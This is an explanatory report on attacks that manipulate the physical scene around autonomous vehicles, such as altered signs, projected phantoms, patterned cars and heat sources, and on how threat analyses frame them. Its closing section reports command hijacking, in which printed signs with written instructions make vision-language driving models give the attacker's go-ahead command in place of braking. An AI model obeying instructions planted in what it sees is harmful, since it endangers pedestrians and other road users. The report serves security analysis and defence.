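# Sensor-Channel Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles: Threat Analysis When the Attacker Has No Software Access

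## How an autonomous vehicle perceives the road and how its security is analysed

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer system does some or all of the driving. SAE International, a vehicle engineering association, sorts these systems into levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the system drives everywhere and in all conditions). Up to Level 2, a human driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the human must take over when the system prompts. At Level 4, the system must drive without human help within the area and conditions its makers specified. Higher levels depend more on the system's own perception of the road because a human watches it less.

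An autonomous vehicle perceives the road mostly through sensors. The scene is everything physical around the vehicle that its sensors can register, such as the road, signs, light and other road users. The sensor channel is the path by which physical energy from outside becomes input to the vehicle's AI. In a sensor-channel attack, the attacker uses only this path, by changing something in the scene or aiming energy at a sensor, and never touches the vehicle's code or networks. Many security analyses consider only attackers of this kind. These analyses rely on the no-software-access assumption, which is that the attacker cannot read or change the vehicle's code, model, memory or internal data while the vehicle operates.

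### One sign, from light to braking

Suppose a car is approaching a school at 50 km/h, and a sign lowers the limit to 30 km/h. Sunlight reflects off the sign and passes through the windscreen and camera lens to an image sensor, a chip whose cells convert the light they receive during a short exposure into a grid of pixel values. If the sign is 70 cm across and the camera spreads 1,920 pixels over a 60-degree view, the sign is about 26 pixels wide at 50 metres and about 64 at 20 metres. That small patch contains all the information about the sign that this camera gives to later processing stages.

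A neural network, a model whose numerical weights are learned from labelled images, then searches the picture. Detection means finding the patch and drawing a box around it. Classification means assigning it a type, here "speed limit 30", usually with a confidence score. Some designs use one network for both, while others pass the cropped patch to a second network. The car takes a little over two seconds to cover the 30 metres between those two distances, so a camera that takes 30 pictures a second captures about 65. A tracker links the detections from picture to picture and combines them into one sign with one value, so a single wrong result is less likely to matter.

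The planner receives that value and lowers the target speed to 30, and the controller applies the brakes. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) treats this sequence of sensing, perception, planning and control as the standard design. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, lanes and signs, which in the paper's example it forwards to the planner. The planner does not observe the street directly, so if the list contains a speed limit of 80, it uses that limit unless a map or some other check contradicts it.

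A camera measures the brightness and colour of incoming light but does not directly measure distance. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a cloud of points with accurate distances. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It measures distance and relative speed and works in fog and darkness, but it captures shapes only coarsely. For the school sign, lidar may confirm that a flat plate stands at the roadside, but it will not normally show which number is on it, so the vehicle relies on the camera to read the number.

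Some of an autonomous vehicle's input comes from sources other than sensors. *Automated driving as an AI application area*, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), lists radio connections and storage media in the vehicle alongside cameras and lidar as sources of data for the AI. The vehicle can therefore also receive a speed limit from a stored map or a radio message. These paths are digital interfaces, meaning any routes other than sensing by which data or code enters the vehicle.

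The design above is modular, and its separate parts pass each other results that an engineer can inspect. An end-to-end model replaces most of the chain with one network that turns sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands. BSI allows for both arrangements, since conventional software may process the AI's output further, or the output may control steering, brakes and accelerator directly. In an end-to-end car, the value "30" may never exist as a separate number. An analyst can then check only whether the car slowed down, not whether it read the sign correctly.

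### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. A person would usually overlook or dismiss the alteration.

A toy classifier shows how small changes to many pixels can have a large effect. Suppose it chooses between "30" and "80" by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values (all between 0 and 1) by a weight and adding the products. It outputs "80" if the total is above zero and "30" otherwise. A clean picture of the school sign gives −3, so the classifier outputs "30". The weights have an average absolute value of 0.05. If every pixel is shifted by 0.01, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the total rises by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5, to +2. The classifier now outputs "80", although each pixel has changed by only one per cent of its range.

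Real networks are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that the weakness may come from this same fragility of linear decision boundaries in high dimensions, and not only from poor training. If so, more and better training data will not remove it completely.

In the toy example, an attacker who knows the weights can tell from them whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. This is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe how the model behaves, and has to find useful changes by trying inputs and comparing outputs. An attacker standing by a real road may have even less information, seeing only whether a passing car slows down.

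BSI gives the example of a perturbation that makes an AI system recognise a stop sign as a 100 km/h limit, and describes it as easy to generate. The example illustrates the principle but is not evidence about moving cars. The attacker in the toy example set every pixel separately, whereas someone who can only alter the sign changes a surface, which the camera records from many distances and in varying light.

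Adversarial examples differ from poisoning, in which the attacker plants mislabelled pictures in the training data so that the finished model reacts to a chosen trigger, such as the yellow sticky note in BSI's example. The trigger appears in the scene, but the attack works only if the attacker has already tampered with the manufacturer's training process.

### Fault, misjudgement or attack

Suppose the car passes the school at 50 because its planner received a speed limit of 80. The vehicle industry covers the possible causes in separate standards, most of them from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

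| Cause | Discipline and standard | At the school sign |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in electronics or software | Functional safety, ISO 26262 | A memory cell in the camera unit fails and corrupts the image |
| A fault-free system misjudges the situation | Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), ISO 21448 | Low sun and a smear of mud make the 3 resemble an 8 |
| Somebody intends harm | Cybersecurity, ISO/SAE 21434 | Somebody alters the sign so that the classifier outputs 80 |

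Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It assumes that a function is safe as long as it works as designed. That assumption does not hold for perception, because a camera and a network can misread the road even when both are working properly. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway, although nothing has failed. In ISO's terms, the circumstances that led to the mistake are the triggering condition, and the system's limited accuracy is a performance insufficiency.

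An attacker who alters a sign deliberately exploits the same insufficiency. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope. The definitions in ISO's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021) are broad enough to cover a defaced sign, even though nobody has broken into anything and the code may contain no bug. The standard defines a weakness as a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour", which becomes a vulnerability once someone can exploit it as part of an attack. A classifier has such a characteristic if small changes to a sign can make it read 30 as 80.

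Safety and security are harder to separate in engineering practice than in theory. Pavlitska and colleagues analyse camera perception for both together, because the same sensitivity to small disturbances causes accidental failures and makes attacks possible. Making perception more robust to mud may therefore also help a little against vandalism. However, test drives sample only the mud that happens to occur, while an attacker looks for the worst case.

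All of these standards are due to change, though slowly. ISO lists ISO 21448 for revision and has a draft of the next edition of its *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). ISO/SAE 21434 was still in its first edition when Krzeszewski (2025), co-convener of the joint working group, wrote *Roadmap and development status*. He expected development of the second edition to start in 2026 and take more than three years, with no change in scope.

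### A threat analysis of the school sign

ISO/SAE 21434 includes a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) for deciding which attacks deserve attention. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) observe in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* that the standard specifies what an analyst must do but not how to do it. The methods are modular, so the order below is typical but not required.

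The analyst begins by defining the item, which is the component or set of components that implements a vehicle-level function. Here the item is the speed-limit function, made up of the camera, network, tracker, and the part of the planner that sets the target speed. Defining it means drawing its boundary, describing what it does, sketching its architecture and writing down assumptions. According to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), those assumptions concern both the item and the environment in which it operates. At this stage, before considering any attacks, the analyst records the assumption that the attacker has no software access. The speed-limit sign is outside the item because an item consists of equipment and software in the vehicle.

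The next step is to identify the assets. An asset is an "object that has value, or contributes to value", and its properties worth protecting are typically confidentiality, integrity and availability. Pavlitska and colleagues name the integrity of the sensor data, the behaviour of the network and the outputs of perception as the assets that matter for camera perception. The perception output fits an altered sign best. The camera has recorded the altered sign faithfully, so its data have hardly lost their integrity, but the recognised speed limit is wrong.

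A damage scenario describes an adverse consequence that involves the vehicle or one of its functions and affects a road user. In this example, the car drives past the school at 50 or faster and hits a child who is crossing. The threat scenario describes the cause: somebody alters the sign, the classifier outputs 80, and the recognised limit loses its integrity. Several threat scenarios can lead to the same damage scenario. Abouelnaga and Jakobs analyse a speed-limit function of their own in which every attack uses messages, roadside transmitters or stolen authorisation keys, and none uses paint on a sign. Assuming that the attacker has no software access rules out the forged messages but leaves the physical sign open to attack.

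An attack path is the set of deliberate actions that realises a threat scenario. For the sign, the attacker has to choose a location, find an alteration that works on this kind of classifier, and apply it without attracting notice. The attack then succeeds only if the alteration lasts until the right car comes by and no other source of information corrects the reading. Analysts find attack paths from the top down, often by drawing an attack tree that splits a goal into the steps needed to reach it, or from the bottom up, starting with known vulnerabilities. A tree also shows which steps are alternatives and which the attacker must complete together. For the sign, nearly all the steps are required, and a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of these required steps.

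Impact is an estimate of how bad the damage scenario would be for road users. Analysts rate it separately for safety, finances, operation and privacy, each from negligible to severe. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the car needs almost three times as much distance to brake from 50 km/h as from 30 km/h, and a safety rating below severe is hard to justify. The privacy impact is negligible. The ratings depend only on the harm, so they would be the same if a forged radio message had caused it.

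Attack feasibility is a rating of how easily someone could carry out the attack path, on four levels from very low to high. Impact and feasibility determine the risk, a whole number from 1 to 5. ISO permits manufacturers to leave out much of the standard's development and validation work for threats with a risk value of 1. Pavlitska and colleagues rate a comparable case, a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network output an empty road. They rate its impact as high, its feasibility as medium because the attacker must get physically close, and its risk as high. These ratings are expert judgements, each justified in a few words, and another team could defend different ones.

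The last decision is how to treat the risk. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026), the manufacturer can avoid, reduce, share or retain it. The manufacturer might avoid the risk by dropping the feature that adjusts the car's speed to signs, or reduce it by using a classifier that better withstands altered inputs or by cross-checking signs against a map. Sharing the risk means that a supplier or an insurer carries part of it. The manufacturer may also retain the risk, but if it does so on the basis of assumptions, it must record its reasoning as a cybersecurity claim, which it may then need to monitor. Because threats change after a car leaves the factory, *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) calls for updating the TARA throughout the vehicle's life. The analyst then reviews the assumptions in the item definition as well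 as the ratings.

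## The assumption that the attacker has no software access

The no-software-access assumption, which the analyst in the school sign example recorded in the item definition, means that the attacker can neither read nor change the vehicle's software or internal data while the vehicle is operating. Published threat models, which describe what an attacker wants, knows and can do, contain several versions of this assumption, some of which rule out much more than others.

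### Cannot write, cannot read, knows nothing

The weakest version of this assumption is that the attacker cannot write to the system. They cannot alter the network's weights, replace the camera's images or send the planner a false speed limit. A stricter version adds that they cannot read from the system either, so they never see the classifier's confidence score or the planned route. In the strictest version, they know nothing about the system, not even which network it runs.

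Suppose the car near the school uses a network whose weights anyone can download. An attacker can study a copy, find an alteration that makes it classify a 30 sign as 80, and apply that alteration to the real sign. The attacker knows the car's classifier completely but cannot read from or write to the vehicle. The no-software-access assumption still holds, because it concerns only the vehicle in operation.

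*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a study of driving systems built for the CARLA simulator, assumes an attacker with no software access. The attacker has the parameters of the network that processes the camera images, perhaps from a public repository. They cannot modify the model, code or configuration, and have no access to the other sensor inputs, the controller or any hand-written driving rules.

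*Beyond Crash* (2026) separates prior knowledge from live access even more clearly. Its attacker drives ahead of the victim in a car that displays changing images on a rear screen. In one setting, the attacker has the victim's model. In the other, they rely on transfer, using images computed against one model to attack another. In both settings, the attacker cannot see the model's live outputs or the planned route, so they have to use their own cameras or lidar to estimate what the victim is doing.

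An attacker can also have software access while knowing very little about the model. In *AD$^2$* (2026), the attacker may not query the target model or see its parameters, and can only prepare attacks on substitute models. But one of the paper's attacks inserts ghost objects directly into the camera's digital images, which means the attacker can write to the model's input. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "black-box" whether an attack needs software access.

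Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, counted how often researchers made each assumption in attacks published up to the start of 2022. Of 54 attacks, 66.7 per cent were white-box, meaning that the attacker had complete knowledge of the system's design. In another 24.1 per cent, the attacker lacked the model's internals but had some other information, and only 9.3 per cent were black-box. Six attacks (11.1 per cent) needed access to the vehicle's software or its development environment. Even if all six were white-box, 30 other attacks assumed full knowledge of the system but needed no such access, so the typical attacker in this literature is a well-informed outsider. Shen and colleagues found that the later papers in their count tended to assume less knowledgeable attackers, but the 2025 and 2026 studies of driving agents and rear screens still include an attacker who has the model.

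### Physical and on-signal attacks

*Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) places the boundary between outside and inside at the moment the sensor captures data. A physical attack changes the environment or acts on the sensor from outside, while an on-signal attack modifies captured data inside the decision system. The toy attack on the picture of the school sign, which shifted each pixel separately, was on-signal.

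Their physical category covers lasers and other devices, specially made objects, and patches such as stickers. Objects and patches are used in scene-based attacks, which change the scene so that the AI misreads it even though the sensor records it correctly. Devices aimed at the sensor are used for signal injection, which makes the measurement differ from the scene. For example, a laser can make a lidar register an obstacle that isn't there. Neither type of attack requires software access, but signal injection corrupts the sensor data before the AI receives them.

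Modas and colleagues left on-signal attacks out of their survey because they consider them a cybersecurity matter, in which the attacker already has complete access to the system and its signals. "Complete" is too strong, since an intruder may reach only the camera's data. The moment of capture also doesn't perfectly separate attacks that need software access from those that don't. *AD$^2$* describes an attack in which electromagnetic interference disturbs the camera's circuits and adds coloured strips to the image between capture and processing. The attacker stays outside the system and runs no code, but still changes data after the light has reached the sensor.

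Surveys sometimes include attacks that fall outside their own definitions. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) defines a system-level attack as one that manipulates the environment in which the vehicle operates. Yet five of the 21 papers it selected describe other kinds of attack: two install malware, one modifies the trained network's weights, and two poison the model's training. A count of "attacks on autonomous vehicles" taken from such a survey therefore includes some that an outsider could not carry out.

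### The argument for looking only at the sensor channel

Written out in full, the case for restricting the analysis has four steps.

1. Conventional security controls, such as signed software and encrypted networks, protect the digital interfaces.
2. An attacker who controls the software can command the vehicle directly and has no need to fool its AI.
3. Sensors must accept light and echoes from anyone, and a scene carries no signature.
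4. So the AI-specific risk that conventional controls leave lies in the sensor channel.

Whether controls protect the digital interfaces varies between vehicles, and only evidence about a given vehicle can settle it. The rest of the argument depends less on the particular vehicle, so it can be tested while assuming the interfaces are protected.

### Why an intruder might still fool the AI

An intruder who controls only part of a car's software may still need to fool the AI. The camera's pictures travel over one connection, while commands to the brakes and steering usually travel over another, the CAN bus. Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, studied an attacker who can alter the camera's pictures but cannot forge commands, because encryption protects the bus. This attacker has software access but can affect how the car drives only by fooling its perception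 system.

Concealment is another motive that could appeal even to an intruder with full control. Object detectors occasionally misplace or miss objects in normal use, and Jha and colleagues kept their changes small and brief enough to pass for these errors. A forged braking command might leave evidence of a break-in, whereas a camera that briefly lost track of a pedestrian looks like a performance insufficiency of the kind ISO 21448 addresses.

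Jha and colleagues ran about 2,000 simulated drives to test the attack on Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Malware that timed its interference caused accidents in 299 of 568 runs (52.6 per cent), while disturbances at random times caused none. The simulator halted whenever vehicles came within four metres of each other, so the researchers counted any safety margin below four metres as unsafe. They deliberately left aside how an attacker would gain software access and studied only what an attacker could do with it.

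Later researchers have continued to study attackers of this kind. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) assumes that the attacker has already broken in. This attacker has full knowledge of the perception model and can manipulate data passing between the sensors, the model and the control system, but cannot tamper with the hardware. The attacker can also project images into the scene.

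A defender of the argument can fairly reply that the camera link in the 2020 study was vulnerable because its traffic was neither encrypted nor digitally signed. Encryption and signatures are conventional controls, and if such controls work everywhere, this attacker never gets in. The conclusion then holds, but it depends entirely on the protection of the digital interfaces and gets no support from the idea that intruders have no use for perception errors. It also follows that a crash investigator who finds a perception error in the log cannot infer that the cause was in the scene.

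### Why a scene cannot prove where it came from

The step about sensors is stronger. A digital signature lets a receiver check that a message came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has changed it since. Sunlight reflected from a speed-limit sign carries no such signature. A road authority could print a signed code on every sign, but a copied code would pass the same check unless it also named its location. The vehicle must also respond to pedestrians and parked cars, which would carry no code.

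*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists the access and capability an attacker needs for each type of sensor. Attacking a camera requires only a line of sight and low capability, such as a printed patch. Lidar attacks require a calibrated laser, rated medium capability, and radar attacks require radio equipment, rated medium to high. Attacks on ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound, require physical or close-range access and little capability. None of these entries includes a password, a key or a connection to the vehicle. The ratings are broad judgements and do not give the probability of success, but they support the point that a stranger can attack a vehicle through its sensors.

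Satellite positioning, which Modas and colleagues count among the sensors, is a partial exception because its signals come from a known sender that could sign them. This is not possible for the light that reaches a camera. A signature alone would not stop the replay attacks that Modas and colleagues describe, in which an attacker records genuine satellite signals and retransmits them after a delay.

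A physical scene carries no digital signature, so the vehicle cannot reject a road sign based on who put it there. It can still check the sign for consistency, for example by comparing it with a stored map.

### AI-specific risks outside the sensor channel

The conclusion that the sensor channel is the only place where an AI-specific risk remains does not follow from the earlier steps. They establish only that the channel stays open when everything else is protected.

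Gupta and Passerone identify eight ways of attacking a vehicle's vision system, and only one of them, evasion (the use of adversarial examples), covers the altered sign. Several of the others exist only because the vehicle uses a trained model. Model extraction copies the model, membership inference reveals whether a recording was in the training data, and data poisoning corrupts the model before the vehicle is built. A valid signature on a model file proves who released it and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the training images were labeled correctly.

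Read access alone can also be a risk. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of attacks that involve heat, distinguishes two attackers. One stands outside, places or wears heat sources within range of a thermal sensor, and has no access to the vehicle's computer. The other is a "software co-tenant", a program that runs on the same computer without special privileges and samples temperature, power use or processor frequency. An attacker may try to use such a program to obtain information about the model, among other things. The program doesn't need to write to the driving software, so an analysis that rules out only write access would overlook it.

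The argument does support the weaker conclusion that conventional controls, even where they work, leave the sensor channel open to attacks on the AI. This justifies analysing the sensor channel separately, but not assuming that the training data and the model's suppliers are safe.

### What a realistic attacker would do

An intruder with software access has no need to fool the AI, and attackers generally prefer the easiest route to their goal. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, applied the same rule to attackers outside the vehicle and found that much of the research of the time studied attacks that were harder than the available alternatives.

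They asked researchers to state the attacker's action space, meaning the set of changes the attacker can actually make, and distinguished five cases. For a road sign, they would look roughly like this:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker has to use the existing sign, and nobody may be able to notice the change.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker may change the existing sign visibly, so long as people can still see what it is.
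- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may put up any sign they like, provided it looks real.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may make any sign that still carries some required content, whether or not it looks real.
- Unconstrained input: anything goes.

Most of the defences published by 2018 assumed something close to the first case, in which the attacker can make only small numerical changes to a randomly chosen picture. Gilmer and colleagues could not find one compelling real system whose attackers needed to be that subtle. Their best-known counterexample is a knocked-over stop sign. Knocking down the sign requires no knowledge of machine learning, does not depend on the lighting, and leaves no stop sign for the car to detect, whereas a subtle alteration takes expertise to compute and may fail on the deployed system. Wind sometimes knocks signs down too, so a self-driving car has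 to cope with missing signs anyway.

The possibility of knocking over a sign is a strong objection to research on invisible changes, but a weaker one to studying the sensor channel, because the person who knocks it over also changes the scene without software access. The example also shows that an outside attacker does not always need the AI to make an error. If somebody covers a 30 sign with a convincing 80, a classifier that outputs "80" has read it correctly. A robust classifier would not protect children crossing the road, but checking the sign against a map might.

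Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less noticeable attack may give the attacker better deniability and may go undiscovered for longer. A missing sign is likely to be reported sooner than one that merely looks dirty. Deniability also makes a perception error attractive to an attacker with software access. An analyst who uses it to justify studying subtle stickers therefore cannot dismiss software attackers by arguing that they would simply apply the brakes.

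Some recent work assumes a more plausible set of attacker actions. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker covers their own vehicle with a fixed pattern, which passing cars misread as the start of a lane change. The pattern has to be printable but can be visible. The attacker doesn't need to use someone else's sign or a device that switches on at the right moment.

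### A narrow and a broad threat model

Ju and colleagues also give an example of a narrow threat model, in contrast to Gupta and Passerone's broad one.

| | Ju and colleagues | Gupta and Passerone |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A pattern on the attacker's own vehicle | Physical, remote or privileged, depending on the attack |
| Stage | Preparation beforehand, then ordinary traffic | Design, development, testing, deployment and use |
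| Knowledge | The perception model or a substitute for it, but not the later modules | Whatever the particular attack requires |
| Target | The position that perception assigns to one vehicle | Sensor inputs, data, models, outputs and interfaces |
| Ruled out | Sensor spoofing, signal injection and software intrusion | No type of access, though no attacker has every type at once |

In the broad model, an attacker with remote access can manipulate communicated data or signals, and one with privileged access can change stored data, model parameters, software or configurations. Gupta and Passerone assess each attack by the access it needs, rather than assuming a single attacker with every kind of access. An altered sign therefore counts as a physical attack in their model, as it would in a narrow one.

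The narrow model allows Ju and colleagues to follow one attack from the pattern to the brakes. They report hard braking in up to 87.5 per cent of cases, based on computer processing of recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset, not tests with cars on a road. The attacker needs more than the short description suggests, because the method uses a prediction and planning pipeline to choose the most harmful direction for the false movement. An attacker who does not know the victim's own modules needs a stand-in for them.

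Gupta and Passerone's model covers far more routes than the narrow model but compares them only in general terms. It suits a manufacturer checking whether an analysis has left anything out. The narrow model is more useful for finding out whether a certain pattern makes a certain design brake.

### An assumption is not a finding

Researchers can assume that the attacker has no software access to limit the scope of an analysis, without claiming that this is true of real vehicles. One successful break-in can refute that claim for the vehicle concerned. Modas and colleagues limited their scope in this way when they excluded on-signal attacks from their article, so their survey would be no less accurate if every car on the road were easy to hack.

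Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?*, claim that physical attacks needing no internal access are the "most critical and practical" threats to perception, though they note that the size of the risk was still unknown. They then score and rank different physical attacks. The ranking includes no software attacks, so it cannot show that physical attacks are riskier than software attacks.

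Publication counts don't establish whether an attacker could gain software access. Shen and colleagues found that more than half of the attack papers on drones and on speech recognition used software or network routes, compared with 11.1 per cent of those on autonomous driving. They concluded that researchers had neglected these routes in cars, not that the routes were closed. They give map updates and the link to remote operators as examples that no paper in their sample had studied.

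Demonstrations of attacks remain valid if the attacker turns out to have software access, but defences may fail. An altered sign that deceives a car when the attacker has no software access will also deceive it when the attacker has some, because a stronger attacker can do whatever a weaker one can. A check that compares the camera's reading with a map can expose an altered sign, but it does not protect against an intruder who can rewrite the map or the result of the comparison. An analyst who rates the risk at the school as low because of that check is treating the no-software-access assumption as a fact about this car, and needs evidence for it from the analysis of the car's digital interfaces.

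## Which manipulations of the physical scene are in scope

An attacker without software access can repaint a sign, drive a patterned van past the victim, project a picture onto a wall or aim a laser at a lidar. All of these reach the AI through the sensor channel, but they deceive it in different ways, and a defence against one may do nothing against another. An analyst can sort them with four questions:

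1. Does the sensor record the scene faithfully?
2. Does the attacker touch the vehicle?
3. Does the input arrive by sensing, or as data?
4. Is the change deliberate?

For a scene-based attack, the answers are yes, no, by sensing, and yes. For signal injection, the answer to the first question is no, but the attack also uses the sensor channel, so the analysis covers it. An input that arrives as data is outside the sensor channel.

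Faithful recording is the hardest of these to judge. It helps to imagine an identical sensor that nobody is targeting, on a car in the next lane. That car's camera would also record a repainted sign, but its lidar would still measure the road correctly while someone fired a laser at the first car's lidar. A recording can be faithful even if the object is fake, so a camera that takes a sharp picture of a forged sign has worked correctly.

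An attacker can touch the vehicle without having software access, for example to put tape over a camera. Physical contact matters because the attacker has to reach the car while it is standing still and may leave traces that the owner finds. Sensing differs from receiving data because the AI has to interpret measurements of light and echoes, while a radio message already contains a statement, such as "I am braking", in a format that software decodes. An attack is intentional, unlike wear, weather and bad luck, although a neural network may be unable to distinguish the resulting images.

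### Signs, road surfaces and objects

The altered speed-limit sign at the school is the standard example of a scene-based attack, and the four questions have the same answers for a change to the road surface. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which researchers modified the pavement so that a lane detection system misjudged the vehicle's position in its lane. The camera recorded the marks on the road correctly, but the software misinterpreted them.

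An attacker can also add a new object to the scene. In *bAdvertisement* (2022), researchers hid a speed-limit sign in an ordinary lottery advertisement, trying to keep people from noticing it, then printed the advertisement and stuck it to the back of a car. A Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera-based driver-assistance device, in a second car reported the hidden sign as real. The attacker in this scenario works at the printing house, so the person who displays the advertisement may not know about the sign. The change is still deliberate, because the attacker meant it to deceive a vehicle.

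Objects can mislead a detector by their shape as well as by what is printed on them. Curran and colleagues mention objects made to mislead detectors, and clothes whose patterns or materials cause a detector to miss the wearer or label them as something else. More recent research covers the same classes but pays more attention to vehicles with several kinds of sensor. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies published between 2019 and 2025 and found that most attacked a single sensor, although a few used objects that disturb cameras, lidar and radar together.

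### Other vehicles

The attacker's own car is part of the victim's scene. Ju and colleagues produced a false lane change with a patterned car. This is a scene-based attack, like the altered sign, because the camera recorded the pattern accurately and the attacker touched only their own car. Moving through traffic affects how hard the pattern is to design, but not how an analyst should classify the attack.

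Provocative driving is harder to classify. Suppose a driver in the next lane swerves towards an autonomous vehicle and back, hoping to make it brake. The driver acts deliberately, nobody touches the vehicle, and the sensors record a real movement. But perception may be entirely correct, since the other car did swerve. Braking may be the right response, and a more robust detector would not change that response. The AI errs only if it mistakes the feint for a full lane change, which is a mistake in predicting what the other driver will do next.

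Provocative driving therefore belongs in an analysis of the sensor channel, because it deliberately manipulates the scene without software access. It counts as a scene-based attack on the AI only when the AI misjudges the manoeuvre. The convincing forged 80 sign discussed earlier also belongs in the analysis, but it is not an attack on the AI, because a classifier reads it correctly. An analyst who records only perception errors will miss both manipulations.

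### Phantoms on walls and screens

*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) defines a phantom as an image without depth used to make a driver-assistance system perceive a real object. A projector or a digital screen can produce one. In *MobilBye* (2019), an early example, researchers used a drone to project a speed-limit sign while a car with a Mobileye 630 PRO drove through a town. The device reported a limit of 90 km/h on a road where the limit was 30. In another test, they projected numbers that do not appear on real signs. The device ignored most of them but read 69 as 60, 71 as 70 and 88 as 80, apparently because it matched them to limits it was designed to recognize.

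After testing the Mobileye device, Nassi and colleagues tested a Tesla Model X. The Tesla braked for a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road, and it stopped for a stop sign that appeared for an eighth of a second in an advertisement on a digital billboard. *Demo* (Nassi and colleagues, 2021) describes a later demonstration on a university road, where a television set replaced the billboard and the sign appeared for half a second. The Tesla, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged, stopped in the middle of the road.

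No sensor failed in these tests. The screen showed a stop sign, and the camera recorded it. The car also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could have shown that the projected pedestrian had no depth, but it acted on the camera's data. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, though they could only infer this from the car's behaviour. A phantom is a scene-based attack by the four questions.

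The billboard version of the phantom attack is in scope, even though the attacker would have to hack an internet-connected billboard to change its advertisement. The no-software-access assumption applies to the vehicle's software, not to the billboard operator's computers. Nassi and colleagues used their own screen and never hacked a billboard.

These results come from products on sale around 2020 and may not hold for current cars. Researchers are still studying attacks that use displayed images, such as the rear-screen attack in *Beyond Crash*.

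### Heat

Some vehicles carry thermal cameras, which record heat and so can show pedestrians and animals at night. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* compares three studies of attacks on these cameras. In one, a board of small light bulbs lowered a detector's average precision for pedestrians by 34.5 per cent in recorded video. Average precision reflects both missed people and false alarms. In another, people wore hot and cold patches that changed their thermal outline. Both attacks are scene-based because the camera recorded heat that was really there.

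The remaining study, *Heat is On*, makes it harder to judge whether a sensor has recorded the scene faithfully. A thermal camera processes its raw measurements before it outputs a picture, for example by evening out the contrast. The researchers placed heat sources so that this processing enlarged them into shapes a detector would take for objects. In real-world tests, they reported false obstacles in up to 91 per cent of cases and errors in detecting pedestrians in up to 100 per cent. The raw measurements were accurate, but the picture exaggerated them. An identical camera in the next lane would exaggerate them too, because the processing was working as designed. It therefore makes sense to treat the attack as scene-based and to record the camera's processing as part of the weakness.

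According to the survey's 2026 assessment, all three attacks would be highly practical against vehicles that use thermal cameras at night. The survey also warns that a false heat source could have the most influence in darkness, when ordinary cameras become unreliable and a vehicle may rely most on its thermal camera.

### Signs that give orders

Some experimental driving systems decide what the vehicle should do using a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and outputs text. DriveLM, for example, gives the model pictures from six cameras, prompts it with a series of questions about the road, and then prompts it for an action. Because the model can read text in the pictures, an attacker can try to influence the action by placing written words in view of the cameras.

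In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied this attack, which they called command hijacking. Their attacker can show a printed sign to the vehicle's cameras but cannot touch the vehicle or alter the images it captures. The attacker has no access to the model's weights but can query the same model beforehand and knows the standing instructions the vehicle's designers gave it. The researchers tested the signs on two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weights InternVL2.5.

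In the driving test, a car waits while pedestrians cross in front of it, and the correct command is to brake. The researchers added the signs digitally to pictures from the nuScenes dataset. On the pictures used to develop the signs, GPT-4o gave the attacker's command in 81.8 per cent of cases and InternVL in 54.7 per cent. The researchers then tried the same signs on new pictures, and printed other signs for a small robotic car that had to stop behind a second robot. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's command.

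| Test | GPT-4o without sign | GPT-4o with sign | InternVL without sign | InternVL with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New driving pictures | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on the robot ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign beside the path | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

In the columns without a sign, InternVL still gave the attacker's command for a third of the new driving pictures, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made few such mistakes without a sign and was far easier to redirect with one. Burbano and colleagues attribute its vulnerability on new pictures to better text recognition. If they are right, models that read more accurately may be easier to command.

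GPT-4o read the printed sign correctly, but it wrongly gave a stranger's instruction to go ahead more weight than what it could see. Its explanation mentioned the robot in its path and the possibility of a crash, but then interpreted the sign as suggesting that it was safe to move forward. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked on the driving system, so a bystander might not understand the instruction.

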